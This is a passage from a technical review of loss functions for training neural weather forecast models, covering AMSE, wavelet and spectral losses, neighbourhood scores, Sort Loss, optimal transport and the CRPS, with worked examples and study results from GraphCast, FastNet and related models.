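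AMSE starts from the squared error at one scale, $P_x+P_y-2\sqrt{P_xP_y}\,\text{Coh}_k$, where $P_x$ is the power of the forecast and $P_y$ that of the truth. Subtracting $2\sqrt{P_xP_y}$ and adding it back splits this into two parts:

$$\text{MSE}_k=\left(\sqrt{P_x}-\sqrt{P_y}\right)^2+2\sqrt{P_xP_y}\,(1-\text{Coh}_k)$$

The first part is the error in strength, and it is zero when the forecast has the right amount of variation. The second is the error in pattern, but its multiplier, $\sqrt{P_xP_y}$, includes the forecast's own strength. A model that cannot improve its coherence can still reduce this part by weakening its waves. Subich and colleagues removed that option by replacing the multiplier with the larger of the two powers:

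$$\text{AMSE}=\sum_k\left[\left(\sqrt{P_x}-\sqrt{P_y}\right)^2+2\max(P_x,P_y)\,(1-\text{Coh}_k)\right]$$

For a single variable whose true variance is 1, a forecast of strength $s$ and correlation $\rho$ has

$$\text{AMSE}=(s-1)^2+2\max(s^2,1)\,(1-\rho)$$

When $s$ is below 1, the second term stays at $2(1-\rho)$ and the first shrinks as $s$ rises towards 1. Above 1, the loss grows with $s$. The minimum is therefore at $s=1$ for every correlation. The table shows both losses for a correlation of 0.3.

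| Forecast strength $s$ | Squared error | AMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.89 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 2.06 |

AMSE is zero only when forecast and truth are identical, and it has no settings to tune. It has to compare each scale separately. Suppose continental waves have 100 times the power of ripples 400 km long. If the loss compared only total power, a model could leave out the ripples and compensate by raising the amplitude of the continental waves by 0.5%.

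The formula penalises excess variation more than missing variation. At a correlation of 0.3, a forecast 5% too weak adds 0.0025 to the loss, while one 5% too strong adds about 0.15. This matters when the true strength is uncertain. If the waves are equally likely to have a strength of 0.8 or 1.2, and the correlation is still 0.3, a forecast strength of 0.8 gives the lowest expected AMSE. AMSE therefore guarantees full strength only when the amount of variation at each scale is predictable, even if its position is not.

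Subich and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for the global atmosphere. If a forecast is realistic but partly wrong at scales of 2,000 km, the error would mostly change where the variation at 100 km occurs, not how much of it there is. The assumption is weaker for rain, which can be intense over a region one day and absent the next.

AMSE can also serve as a score. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for neural models that imitate simulated climates of potentially habitable exoplanets, reports the square root of AMSE alongside RMSE. The ratio of the two was between 1.09 and 1.14 for every method, so smoothing had little effect on how the methods compared.

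### Fine-tuning GraphCast

Subich and colleagues used AMSE to fine-tune a quarter-degree version of GraphCast with 13 pressure levels. They trained it on the starting states of ECMWF's HRES forecasts from 2016 to 2021, first for 25,000 updates on single six-hour steps and then on rollouts of up to three days. This took 26.2 GPU-days, whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They kept the run short because a one-degree version of GraphCast had quickly adjusted the strength of its waves during training.

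The test covered 2022. The researchers measured effective resolution as the scale at which a forecast had lost 25% of the real atmosphere's power, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. At five days, the original GraphCast's forecasts reached that threshold at wavenumber 32, a wavelength of about 1,250 km.

The same criterion did not work for the new version, which was slightly too smooth at intermediate scales but recovered its power at finer ones. In long forecasts, it had too much power at wavelengths shorter than about 160 km, so the researchers used 160 km as its effective resolution. The reported improvement from 1,250 km to 160 km therefore compares the wavelength where the old version has too little detail with the wavelength where the new one has too much. The gain in realistic detail is clear, but the nearly eightfold improvement depends on this change of criterion.

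The excess was worse in a version trained only on single steps. Its power became too high at wavelengths below about 450 km, and its long forecasts matched the truth less closely at every scale. Training on rollouts corrected much of this noise but also introduced the slight smoothing at intermediate scales, possibly because each forecast then had to be both accurate and a good starting point for the next step.

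The restored detail improved forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity. For forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022, the original GraphCast made cyclones too weak, and increasingly so at longer lead times. The AMSE version kept them about as strong as in the HRES data, although those data also understate intensity compared with the official record of storm tracks. Errors in cyclone position were the same for both versions. This is consistent with cyclones being steered by winds on scales of thousands of kilometres, which GraphCast already predicted well. Both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak.

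Surface winds showed a similar improvement. At North American weather stations, the original model's five-day forecasts underestimated wind speeds across the whole range from light to strong. The AMSE version matched the distribution in the HRES data, but in winter the strongest 2% of winds in those data started at about 10 metres per second, compared with about 11.5 at the stations. A loss that compares forecasts with an analysis cannot correct extremes that the analysis understates.

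### How much the ensembles improved

Random noise could also restore a power spectrum, so Subich and colleagues checked whether the new detail was useful. In the lagged-ensemble test, spread increased, CRPS improved for most variables and lead times, and the error of the ensemble mean changed little. Brenowitz and colleagues had found that longer training rollouts reduced the spread in their tests of SFNO, but with AMSE, the single-step and rollout versions of GraphCast had similar spread at long lead times for most variables.

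Some of the improvement in CRPS came from the extra training. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of GraphCast on the same schedule with squared and absolute error. The table compares all the versions at five days, and lower values are better.

| Version of GraphCast | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | West–east wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
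| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Fine-tuned, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Fine-tuned, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Fine-tuned, AMSE | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

For geopotential, which measures the height of a pressure level, more than half of the gain also appears in the copy trained further on squared error. Across these four variables at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 days, AMSE beat squared error in 10 of 12 comparisons, but absolute error had the best score in eight. CRPS is built from absolute errors, which may favour a model trained on them. The results support using AMSE to restore detail without damaging an ensemble, but they do not show that it is the best way to lower CRPS.

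Precipitation forecasts improved only slightly at long lead times and got worse at short ones. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rain being patchy and never negative, so waves that rise and fall around an average describe it poorly.

### FastNet and the side effects of a spectral loss

FastNet is a global neural model from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025, journal version 2026) tested three changes to the model's loss on a version with a grid of about one degree, and evaluated the results on data from 2022.

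The first change was to fine-tune with AMSE. Because atmospheric power falls so steeply towards fine scales that errors there hardly affect the total, the researchers gave higher wavenumbers more weight. They also added weights to balance the variables. These weights are settings that the original AMSE did not need. Fine-tuning kept power much closer to ERA5 over a wide range of scales but raised RMSE by a few percent. In forecasts of Hurricane Ian, it recovered more of the storm's structure and wind speed, but the central pressure remained too high, probably because of the coarse grid.

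AMSE did not remove a spurious rise in power near wavenumber 100. That wavenumber matches the two-degree spacing of FastNet's internal mesh, so the rise came from the architecture. It grew with lead time and partly offset the power lost to blurring, so for two variables the spectral error appeared to shrink in longer forecasts. Like RMSE, a power spectrum can fail as a proxy, because it does not distinguish real detail from artefacts at the same scale.

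The second change targeted these artefacts by also penalising errors in horizontal gradients, the rates at which a field changes from west to east and from south to north. A faint pattern that barely alters pressure can strongly alter its gradient. In the baseline model's forecasts of Storm Ciarán, winds calculated from the pressure field had a honeycomb texture that followed the model's internal mesh. Adding the gradient penalty removed this texture, but RMSE rose, and at long lead times the forecasts placed the storm's centre well west of its true position.

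The third change concerned wind. Models usually predict its west–east and south–north components separately. If a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to come from the north-west or the south-west, averaging the components gives a westerly wind of only 7.1 metres per second. Dunstan and colleagues instead calculated the loss from speed and direction, with speed weighted five times as heavily as direction. This reduced the model's tendency to forecast winds that were too weak, although it still forecast the strongest winds too rarely. Direction became less accurate in strong winds, as expected given the heavier weight on speed.

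A final version combined all three changes and kept their main benefits. The researchers report that its squared error was very similar to that of a model trained on squared error alone. They describe the work as a proof of principle because they did not search for the best weights.

### Adding location with wavelets

A wave with an exact wavelength extends across the whole map, so correcting its strength affects the forecast everywhere. A wavelet is a short burst of waves that fades out on either side, so it has a location as well as a scale. *Scale-Aware and Spatially-Localised Optimisation of Kilometre-Scale MLWP Models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026) uses wavelets to build a version of AMSE for detailed regional forecasts.

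Their loss splits a map into a series of levels $j$, from fine to coarse, and six orientations $o$. Each location $r$ in a level has a complex coefficient $z_{j,o}(r)$, which records the strength and phase of the detail there. With hats marking the forecast, the power and coherence are

$$P_{j,o}=\sum_r|z_{j,o}(r)|^2,\qquad \rho_{j,o}=\frac{\sum_r\text{Re}\left[\hat z_{j,o}(r)\,z^*_{j,o}(r)\right]}{\sqrt{\hat P_{j,o}\,P_{j,o}}}$$

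The loss for each level and orientation has the same form as AMSE:

$$L_{j,o}=\left(\sqrt{\hat P_{j,o}}-\sqrt{P_{j,o}}\right)^2+2\max(\hat P_{j,o},P_{j,o})\,(1-\rho_{j,o})$$

After removing all these details, a smooth map $l_J$ remains, and ordinary squared error is enough for it. The complete loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_j\alpha_j\sum_o L_{j,o}+\lVert\hat l_J-l_J\rVert^2\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of grid points and $\alpha_j$ is a weight for each level, which the researchers set to 1.

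The first part of $L_{j,o}$ compares power summed over the whole map, so too much detail over Wales can still offset too little over Scotland. The coherence part pairs forecast and true coefficients at the same location, so it depends on where the detail is.

To see how this affects training, the researchers blurred a temperature map and calculated how each loss would correct it. The Fourier version of AMSE spread its corrections over much of the map. The wavelet loss made them mostly on land, particularly around mountains such as the Scottish Highlands, where the blur had removed real detail.

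### Forecasts for the United Kingdom

Chappell and colleagues then trained three versions of a new FastNet model that forecasts on a 31 km global grid and a 1.5 km grid over the UK. One version used squared error, one used the Fourier version of AMSE, and one used the wavelet loss. They ran each version every six hours in 2023, forecasting up to ten days ahead, and compared surface forecasts with measurements from 114 weather stations.

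The squared-error version generally had a slightly lower RMSE, particularly for rain. The wavelet version generally did better on HiRA, most clearly for wind. HiRA scores the forecast values in a neighbourhood around each station. For rain one day ahead, the wavelet version also had a higher FSS than both alternatives at most thresholds and neighbourhood sizes, with the largest gains for heavy rain and wide neighbourhoods. Chappell and colleagues caution that a better HiRA score doesn't prove that the forecasts contained the right features in slightly wrong places, because better local averages or intensities could also raise the score.

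The power spectra differed much more than these scores did. For wind and rain, training with squared error lost a great deal of fine-scale power. The Fourier loss restored some of it, and the wavelet loss came closest to the Met Office's analyses. The wavelet loss also suppressed most of the artefacts from the internal mesh, which AMSE did not do in the earlier FastNet study.

The comparison with squared error is a good test of the wavelet loss because both versions used their respective losses throughout training and for both grids. The comparison with the Fourier loss is less even because that version started from the model trained on squared error and used AMSE only for the UK grid, and only in the last two of four training stages. It kept squared error for the global grid. Some of the wavelet version's advantage may therefore come from using a detail-preserving loss for longer and on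 both grids, rather than from the wavelets themselves.

All three versions forecast too little heavy rain, especially when the researchers compared momentary rainfall rates with radar. The wavelet loss has the same form as AMSE, which favours the weaker outcome when the amount of variation is uncertain, and this could contribute to the shortfall. The rain maps also lacked the long streaks that moving showers leave in six-hour totals. The loss compares each forecast time separately, so it has no term for how rain moves from one time to the next.

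An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Spatially Sharper Precipitation Prediction via Global-Local Frequency Guidance*, addressed a similar weakness in the 2024 Fourier loss for rain by adding amplitude and correlation losses based on the same kind of wavelet. They tested the combined loss on forecasts for one to three days ahead. Compared with squared error, it reduced LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, from 0.198 to 0.107. For one-day forecasts, it also brought the distribution of rain amounts closer to the truth than the Fourier loss alone did, by about 24% within local regions and 52% globally. LPIPS is weaker evidence than the rainfall distributions because it relies on a network trained on photographs, a limitation Yan and colleagues had noted.

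### Detail that a forecast cannot know

A single sharp forecast shows detail that the model cannot predict. At a scale where the correlation with the truth is 0.3, only 9% of the variance in a full-strength forecast matches the real weather. The other 91% is unrelated, but all the detail on the map looks equally certain. Someone planning around one sharp band of rain could be misled more than someone looking at a blurred forecast.

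Subich and colleagues reply that producing realistic weather and representing uncertainty are separate problems. Physics-based models also produce detail they cannot predict, and ensembles represent the uncertainty. Subich and colleagues also cite a large ensemble built from 29 separately trained neural networks, which represented uncertainty well even though each member was too smooth. Some uses, such as combining a forecast with new observations or guiding a physics-based model, need a single realistic state, so smooth forecasts are less suitable for them.

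This is a good defence of using sharp forecasts as ensemble members, and the lagged-ensemble results support it. But a forecast can have the correct power spectrum and still be physically implausible. If a compact storm of strength 10 is equally likely to strike either of two distant places, the pattern with the highest expected coherence is the average, which has a storm in both. AMSE raises that pattern to the correct total power, giving each storm a strength of about 7.1.

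| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected AMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Storms of strength 5 in both places | 50 | 67 |
| Storms of strength 7.1 in both places | 59 | 59 |
| One storm of strength 10, in either place | 100 | 100 |

The forecast with the lowest expected AMSE has the right amount of detail, but it shows two storms when only one can occur. If the storm could occur in any of four places, the forecast would show four storms at half strength.

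Subich and colleagues compared 3.5-day forecasts from the original and AMSE versions of GraphCast for Storm Eunice, which struck north-western Europe in February 2022. They filtered the forecasts to show only features smaller than about 800 km. The two versions had very similar patterns, and the AMSE version mainly made them stronger, which fits the calculation above. This helps if the original forecast had the right storm but made it too weak, as with Hurricane Ian, but it does not help determine which of two possible storms will occur.

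An ensemble can represent uncertainty about a storm's location by showing one full-strength storm in each member, in different places. Dunstan and colleagues suggest that some of the trade-offs they found between accuracy and realism may disappear when developers train models to produce probabilities instead of a single forecast.

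## Losses that tolerate displacement

Because of the double penalty, squared error often scores a forecast with a slightly misplaced storm worse than one with no storm. Losses such as AMSE restore the storm's strength but still compare forecast and truth at the same locations. Researchers have tried four ways to reduce the penalty for a near miss: comparing neighbourhoods, comparing sorted values, aligning storms before comparing them, and penalising the distance rain would have to move to match the truth. Each method ignores some information, and a network can exploit whatever its loss ignores. The storm's position also remains uncertain, so a single forecast still has to compromise, sometimes on the storm's position instead of its strength.

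### Comparing neighbourhoods

The fractions skill score (FSS) compares event coverage within neighbourhoods. It was already established when Lagerquist and colleagues first trained networks on it in 2021. In *Can We Integrate Spatial Verification Methods into Neural Network Loss Functions* (2022), Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff extended the idea to other scores and called the results spatially enhanced loss functions.

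The ordinary FSS depends on whether each cell exceeds a threshold. A small change in a network's output usually leaves that yes-or-no answer unchanged, so training gets no indication of which way to adjust. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff replaced the yes-or-no forecast with a probability:

$$L_{\text{FSS}}=\frac{\sum_g(\bar p_g-\bar y_g)^2}{\sum_g(\bar p_g^2+\bar y_g^2)}$$

Here $\bar p_g$ is the average forecast probability in a square around cell $g$, and $\bar y_g$ is the fraction of that square where a storm occurred. Neural-network software can already differentiate this kind of local average.

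For most of the other scores, they changed only the observations. Their neighbourhood version of the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast, is

$$L_{\text{Brier}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_g\left(p_g-y_g^{\max}\right)^2$$

where $G$ is the number of cells and $y_g^{\max}$ is 1 if a storm occurs anywhere in the neighbourhood. The best forecast under this loss is the probability of a storm nearby, which is higher than the probability of a storm in the cell itself.

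Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff trained the same network design with 336 different losses to predict thunderstorms around Taiwan one hour ahead. The network received satellite images at seven infrared wavelengths from three recent times, and radar maps showed where storms occurred on a grid with a spacing of just over 1 km. Of the losses, 48 used neighbourhoods between 1 and 25 cells wide, and 288 used Fourier or wavelet filters to select a range of spatial wavelengths.

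The first version of the loss applied the Fourier filter to both the forecast and the observations. It therefore ignored the wavelengths that the filter removed, and the networks produced erratic patterns at those wavelengths. Filtering only the observations solved the problem, because anything the network added at those wavelengths then counted as an error. The final version is a pixel-wise comparison in which the filter changes only the map that the network has to match.

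Many losses produced poor forecasts. Training on the critical success index led to large areas with probabilities above 95%, while training on the Dice coefficient, which gives equal credit for correctly predicting storms and their absence, kept probabilities below 5%. Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff ranked the 120 more sensible networks on all 336 measures and grouped the results by the 40 spatial filters they used. A network trained on the FSS with a neighbourhood of one cell, which makes it a pixel-wise loss, ranked first for 20 filters. A version with wavelengths shorter than about 10 km removed from the observations ranked first for 13.

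The researchers suggest that pixel-wise training did well because the double penalty is not a major problem one hour ahead. In a two-hour test, losses using neighbourhoods 5 to 13 cells wide did much better than any pixel-wise loss. However, the network trained on the one-cell fractions skill score (FSS) failed to converge at two hours, and they did not retrain it, so the test is weak evidence that the advantage of neighbourhood losses grows with lead time.

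The winning pixel-wise loss also differs from ordinary squared error, because the FSS divides by the amount of storm in the two maps. Antonio and Aitchison (2025) give an equivalent formula for the score, in which $f$ and $x$ are the forecast and observed fractions:

$$\text{FSS}=\frac{\sum 2fx}{\sum(f^2+x^2)}$$

Suppose a storm will hit one of four cells, each equally likely, and the forecast gives every cell the same probability $p$. With a neighbourhood of one cell, the fractions skill score (FSS) is $2p/(4p^2+1)$, which is highest at $p=0.5$, twice the true probability. If every neighbourhood contains all four cells, the observed fraction is always 0.25, so the correct probability of 0.25 gets a perfect score.

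This may partly explain why spatial filters improved calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and how often storms occur. The final comparison included five networks trained with a spatial filter, which was spectral in four cases. All five were better calibrated than the network trained on the pixel-wise FSS, even though calibration was tested pixel by pixel. The difference was statistically significant for four of the five. The networks were about equally good at distinguishing places with storms from places without them.

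An ordinary neighbourhood average weights cells at the edge and centre equally. To avoid this, Prosi, Otte and Butz (2024), in *Dynamic Locally Binned Density Loss*, trained a network to predict the distribution of rain amounts around each cell, with different weights for different parts of the neighbourhood. They shifted the emphasis from large neighbourhoods to small ones during training, so the network first learned roughly where rain would fall and later learned to place it more precisely. They report large improvements but give no figures.

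A loss that compares patches can still penalise displacement. *Less is more* (Marey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, a model that adds detail to weather maps. CASPER's loss includes structural similarity, which compares the average, variability and covariance within patches. The covariance pairs values at the same location, so a displaced feature scores badly. This matters less for CASPER's task because the network receives the terrain and land use that determine where much of the detail belongs.

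### Comparing sorted values

Probability matching, which Ebert proposed in 2001, restores heavy rain to an ensemble's average map. It keeps the map's spatial pattern but replaces the rain amounts with the distribution found in the individual members. Cao, Chen and Feng (2025), in *Improving Extreme Precipitation Prediction Accuracy*, turned this idea into a training loss called Sort Loss.

Sort Loss ranks all the rain amounts in the forecast and in the observations, then compares the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The full version is in *Enhancing Machine Learning Models for Nowcasting and Short-Term Forecasting of Precipitation* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025):

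$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\omega\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(y_{(i)}-\hat y_{(i)}\right)^2$$

The first term is ordinary squared error. In the second, $y_{(i)}$ is the $i$th largest observed amount and $\hat y_{(i)}$ is the $i$th largest forecast amount. As long as no two cells swap ranks, the second term sums the squared differences between fixed pairs of cells, so training can adjust each forecast value in the usual way. Cao and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 10.

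The table shows this loss, calculated with totals instead of averages, for the storm with 4, 8 and 4 mm of rain in a line of ten cells.

| Forecast | Squared error | Sorted squared error | Sort Loss, $\omega=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced by three cells | 192 | 0 | 192 |
| Half strength | 24 | 24 | 264 |
| Smoothed | 28 | 28 | 308 |
| Broken into three showers | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| No storm | 96 | 96 | 1,056 |

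The displaced storm now scores better than the weak and smoothed ones. The broken-up storm scores best, because the sorted term ignores structure as well as position.

Sort Loss keeps information about position only through its squared-error term. For a fixed set of rain amounts, squared error is lowest when the largest amount goes where the conditional mean is highest. The best forecast therefore ranks the cells in the same order as the conditional mean, with amounts

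$$\hat y_{(i)}=\frac{m_{(i)}+\omega\,\bar y_{(i)}}{1+\omega}$$

where $m_{(i)}$ is the $i$th largest value of the conditional mean and $\bar y_{(i)}$ is the average of the $i$th largest observed amount. If a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to fill either of two cells, the conditional mean is 5 in both. The best forecast has 9.5 in one cell and 0.5 in the other, and either cell can have the storm. Squared error alone would give two half-strength storms.

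The formula restores full strength only when the total amount and its distribution are predictable. If the storm has a 50% chance of not occurring, the average largest amount is 5, and the forecast storm is again about half strength.

Cao and colleagues tested Sort Loss on two network designs that predict radar-based storm maps one hour ahead, and on a third that predicts rain up to 12 hours ahead. Compared with both plain squared error and squared error with extra weight on heavy rain, it gave a lower overall bias from light to heavy rain and a more realistic distribution of amounts. Both results are close to what the sorted term directly optimises. The forecasts also kept more small-scale variability, which is better evidence of a wider benefit because the loss does not measure spatial scale.

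### Lining up storms before comparing them

When a map contains one clearly identifiable storm, a loss can compare the storms relative to their own centres:

$$L=\sum_u\left[\hat x(\hat c+u)-x(c+u)\right]^2$$

Here $\hat c$ and $c$ are the forecast and true centres, and $u$ is a position relative to the centre. A forecast storm with the right structure has zero error wherever it is on the map.

*3DTCR* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to tropical cyclones. Its network adds detail to global forecasts from FuXi, the neural model that resembled an ensemble mean at long lead times. A tracking program finds the cyclone in FuXi's forecast and cuts out a window about 1,000 km wide around it. In the second stage of training, the researchers paired this window with one centred on the cyclone in a detailed physics-based simulation. They aligned the windows before the network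 processed the data, so the tracking program did not have to be differentiable.

The generative network learns to turn random noise into a detailed cyclone that fits the FuXi forecast, on a 3 km grid. Liu and colleagues evaluated it on 2,242 forecasts for the western North Pacific in 2024, up to five days ahead. FuXi underestimated the maximum wind by about 17 metres per second on average. The new model's RMSE for maximum wind was 36.5% lower than FuXi's and 8.9% lower than that of ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Its average bias was 60.7% and 28.2% smaller, respectively.

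These results show that the complete system works, but not how much the alignment contributed. The finer grid and the generative method could also have strengthened the winds, and the researchers did not train a version without centring. They did test their two-stage training, which gave better results for the most extreme winds than training the same network from scratch.

3DTCR takes every cyclone's track from FuXi, so its output could show a realistic typhoon heading for the wrong city. Relying on FuXi for the track is reasonable for a tool that adds detail to an existing forecast, but a complete forecasting model would need another loss to train the track.

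### Charging for the distance moved

Optimal transport avoids the need to identify individual storms and still charges for displacement. It finds the cheapest way to turn the forecast map into the observed one by moving rain:

$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j\pi_{ij}=\alpha_i,\quad\sum_i\pi_{ij}=\beta_j$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the forecast rain at place $i$, and $\beta_j$ is the observed rain at place $j$. The plan $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of rain moved from $i$ to $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the penalty per unit moved, usually based on the squared distance.

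Francis, Cotter and Mittermaier (2024), in *Examining Entropic Unbalanced Optimal Transport and Sinkhorn Divergences for Spatial Forecast Verification*, tested this approach on artificial and real rainfall maps. For a circle of rain with a radius of 20 cells, doubling the shift from 40 to 80 cells quadrupled the penalty. Squared error hardly distinguishes these two forecasts, because the circles no longer overlap once the shift reaches 40 cells.

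The time needed to solve an optimal transport problem exactly grows with the cube of the number of points, and *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024) calls an exact solution infeasible on high-resolution global grids. The one-dimensional problem is much easier because sorting solves it. The sorted term in Sort Loss is an optimal transport cost for rain amounts that ignores where the rain falls.

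For two-dimensional maps, Francis and colleagues added an entropy term that spreads the transport plan over more routes. Sinkhorn's algorithm can then find the plan by repeatedly adjusting it to match first one map and then the other. The result changes smoothly with the forecast, so a network can train on it. But the spreading also gives a perfect forecast a cost other than zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting the cost of comparing each map with itself:

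$$S_\varepsilon(\alpha,\beta)=\text{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha,\beta)-\tfrac12\text{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha,\alpha)-\tfrac12\text{OT}_\varepsilon(\beta,\beta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the entropy term. On one graphics processor, a comparison took 2.2 seconds for 40,000 points and 36.6 seconds for about 300,000. GraphCast's first training stage had 300,000 updates. At 36.6 seconds each, one such comparison per update would take about 127 days, for a single variable on a grid less than a third the size of GraphCast's. Training could use a less precise solution, which would be faster.

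Transport losses also respond to uncertainty differently from squared error. Suppose one unit of rain will fall at one of two equally likely points a distance $d$ apart, and the loss is the amount of rain moved times the square of the distance it moves. If a forecast puts all the rain at one point, the loss is equally likely to be zero or $d^2$, so the expected loss is $d^2/2$. If it puts half a unit at each point, half a unit always has to move the full distance, so the loss is also $d^2/2$. If it puts the full unit midway, the rain has to move only $d/2$, so the loss is always $d^2/4$.

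The best forecast under squared transport cost is therefore a full-strength storm midway between the two possible positions, where no storm will occur. Squared error would instead favour a weakened storm at both positions. If a cyclone will pass either east or west of an island, training on squared transport cost would favour a forecast that sends it straight over the island. Using unsquared distance does not solve the problem, because the expected cost is then $d/2$ for all three forecasts.

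Tests by Francis and colleagues suggest that a forecaster cannot improve the score their method gives by enlarging the rain area to increase its overlap with the observations. The tests do not establish their broader conclusion that the method cannot be hedged, because they compared maps whose differences were already known, and hedging on position becomes worthwhile when the outcome is uncertain.

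#### When the total rainfall differs

The basic transport problem requires both maps to have the same total rain, but real forecasts often have too much or too little. Unbalanced transport also allows rain to be added or removed, with a penalty. Beyond a certain distance, which Francis and colleagues call the reach, removing rain from one place and adding it in another incurs a smaller penalty than moving it.

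In the example, suppose the penalty for moving one unit is the squared distance in kilometres, and the penalty for adding or removing one unit is 200. Removing a unit and adding one elsewhere then has a total penalty of 400, the same as moving it 20 km.

| Forecast | Points 10 km apart | Points 50 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm at one point | 50 | 200 |
| Half a storm at each point | 50 | 200 |
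| Full storm midway | 25 | 400 |
| No storm | 200 | 200 |

The midway storm is best when the two points are close, and may then be a harmless compromise. When they are far apart, it is the worst of the four, but a realistic storm does no better than a blank map. With four distant points, the blank map still has a loss of 200, while a full storm at one of them has a loss of 300. Unbalanced transport with this penalty therefore behaves like absolute error beyond its reach, and again rewards leaving out uncertain storms. Other penalties change the details, but *Barycenters for the Hellinger–Kantorovich distance over $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2019) describes the same transition for another unbalanced distance, which moves material over short distances but changes its amount in place over long ones.

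#### From score to training loss

Most of the evidence for optimal transport in forecasting comes from using it to score forecasts. Francis and colleagues compared its scores with expert ratings of three physics-based models on nine occasions in spring 2005. The average ranking of the models agreed with the experts', but the rankings on individual days often did not.

Some generative models train on a different kind of transport distance, as in *Wasserstein GAN-Based Precipitation Downscaling with Optimal Transport for Enhancing Perceptual Realism* (2025). A Wasserstein GAN learns to reduce the distance between the distribution of generated maps and the distribution of real ones. This distance is measured between whole maps rather than between locations on a map, so it does not by itself penalise a small displacement less than a large one.

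### What a network could exploit

Each of these losses can give a good score to a forecast that a meteorologist would reject.

| What the loss compares | What it ignores | Forecast that could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood averages | Arrangement within a neighbourhood | A checkerboard of high and low values |
| Sorted values | Location and shape | Pieces of one storm in several places |
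| Storms aligned by their centres | Track | A realistic cyclone in the wrong place |
| Transport cost | Whether a storm could occur at the forecast position | A full storm between the possible positions |

Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff saw checkerboard patterns with neighbourhoods 25 cells wide and advise keeping neighbourhoods small. Such patterns can arise because different forecasts can have the same neighbourhood averages. Along a line of cells, for example, a probability of 0.3 in every cell and a repeating pattern of 0.9, 0 and 0 have the same average over any three neighbouring cells, so a loss based on those averages gives both the same score.

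Sort Loss can split up a storm's rain. Suppose the storm with 4, 8 and 4 mm is equally likely to occur at either of two distant places. The conditional mean has 2, 4 and 2 mm at each. With a weight of 10, the forecast with the lowest expected loss puts 7.6 mm at the centre of one place, 4 mm at the centre of the other, and 3.8 mm in a cell next to one of those centres. The amounts nearly match the storm's, but neither place has the storm that could occur there.

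Transport losses penalise fragmentation only lightly. In the ten-cell example, restoring the broken-up storm means moving two 4 mm amounts by one cell each, which gives a loss of 8 if distance is squared. Moving the intact but displaced storm back gives 144. Rotation is also hard to identify, because the optimal plan stretches and squeezes a rain band instead of turning it. Empty maps need a special rule. Francis and colleagues tested two penalties, and for one of them they set the score to zero when one map is empty, although the formula would penalise all the missing rain. A training loss that kept this rule would give a blank forecast a perfect score.

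Adding ordinary squared error discourages many of these forecasts, but it also brings back the incentive to weaken uncertain storms. In Sort Loss, for a storm of strength 10 that could be in either of two cells, reducing the weight on the sorted term from 10 to 1 changes the best forecast from 9.5 and 0.5 to 7.5 and 2.5.

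## Training on probability forecasts at each grid point

An ensemble avoids the compromises of a single forecast, because each member can show the full storm in a different place. Training a network to produce such an ensemble requires a loss that is lowest when the members show each outcome as often as it occurs. ECMWF and Google DeepMind use the CRPS for this, although it compares forecast and truth one grid point at a time, as squared error does. GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind ensemble model, used squared error. All these models produce sharp forecasts, so computing the error pixel by pixel does not by itself cause blur.

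### Scores for probabilities

A scoring rule gives a number $S(F,y)$ to a forecast distribution $F$ after the outcome $y$ occurs. Here a lower number is better. If outcomes really follow the distribution $G$, the rule is proper when

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,S(G,y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G}\,S(F,y)\quad\text{for every }F$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected score reaches its minimum only when $F=G$. Under such a rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% gets the best expected score only by stating 30%. Gneiting and Raftery set out the general theory in 2007.

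The weather record contains only one outcome for each starting state, so a network can't be trained directly on the true distribution. But the record covers decades of comparable situations, and the network's average score over them is lowest when its probabilities match how often each outcome followed.

The CRPS is strictly proper for a single quantity, such as the temperature at one grid point:

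$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\right)^2dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$. The second term is 0 for values of $z$ below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The CRPS is therefore a squared error in probability, added up over every possible threshold. For an ensemble of $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$, it becomes

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|$$

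The first term is the members' average distance from the truth, and the second lowers the score as the members move further apart. With one member, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so switching a deterministic network from absolute error to the CRPS would change nothing.

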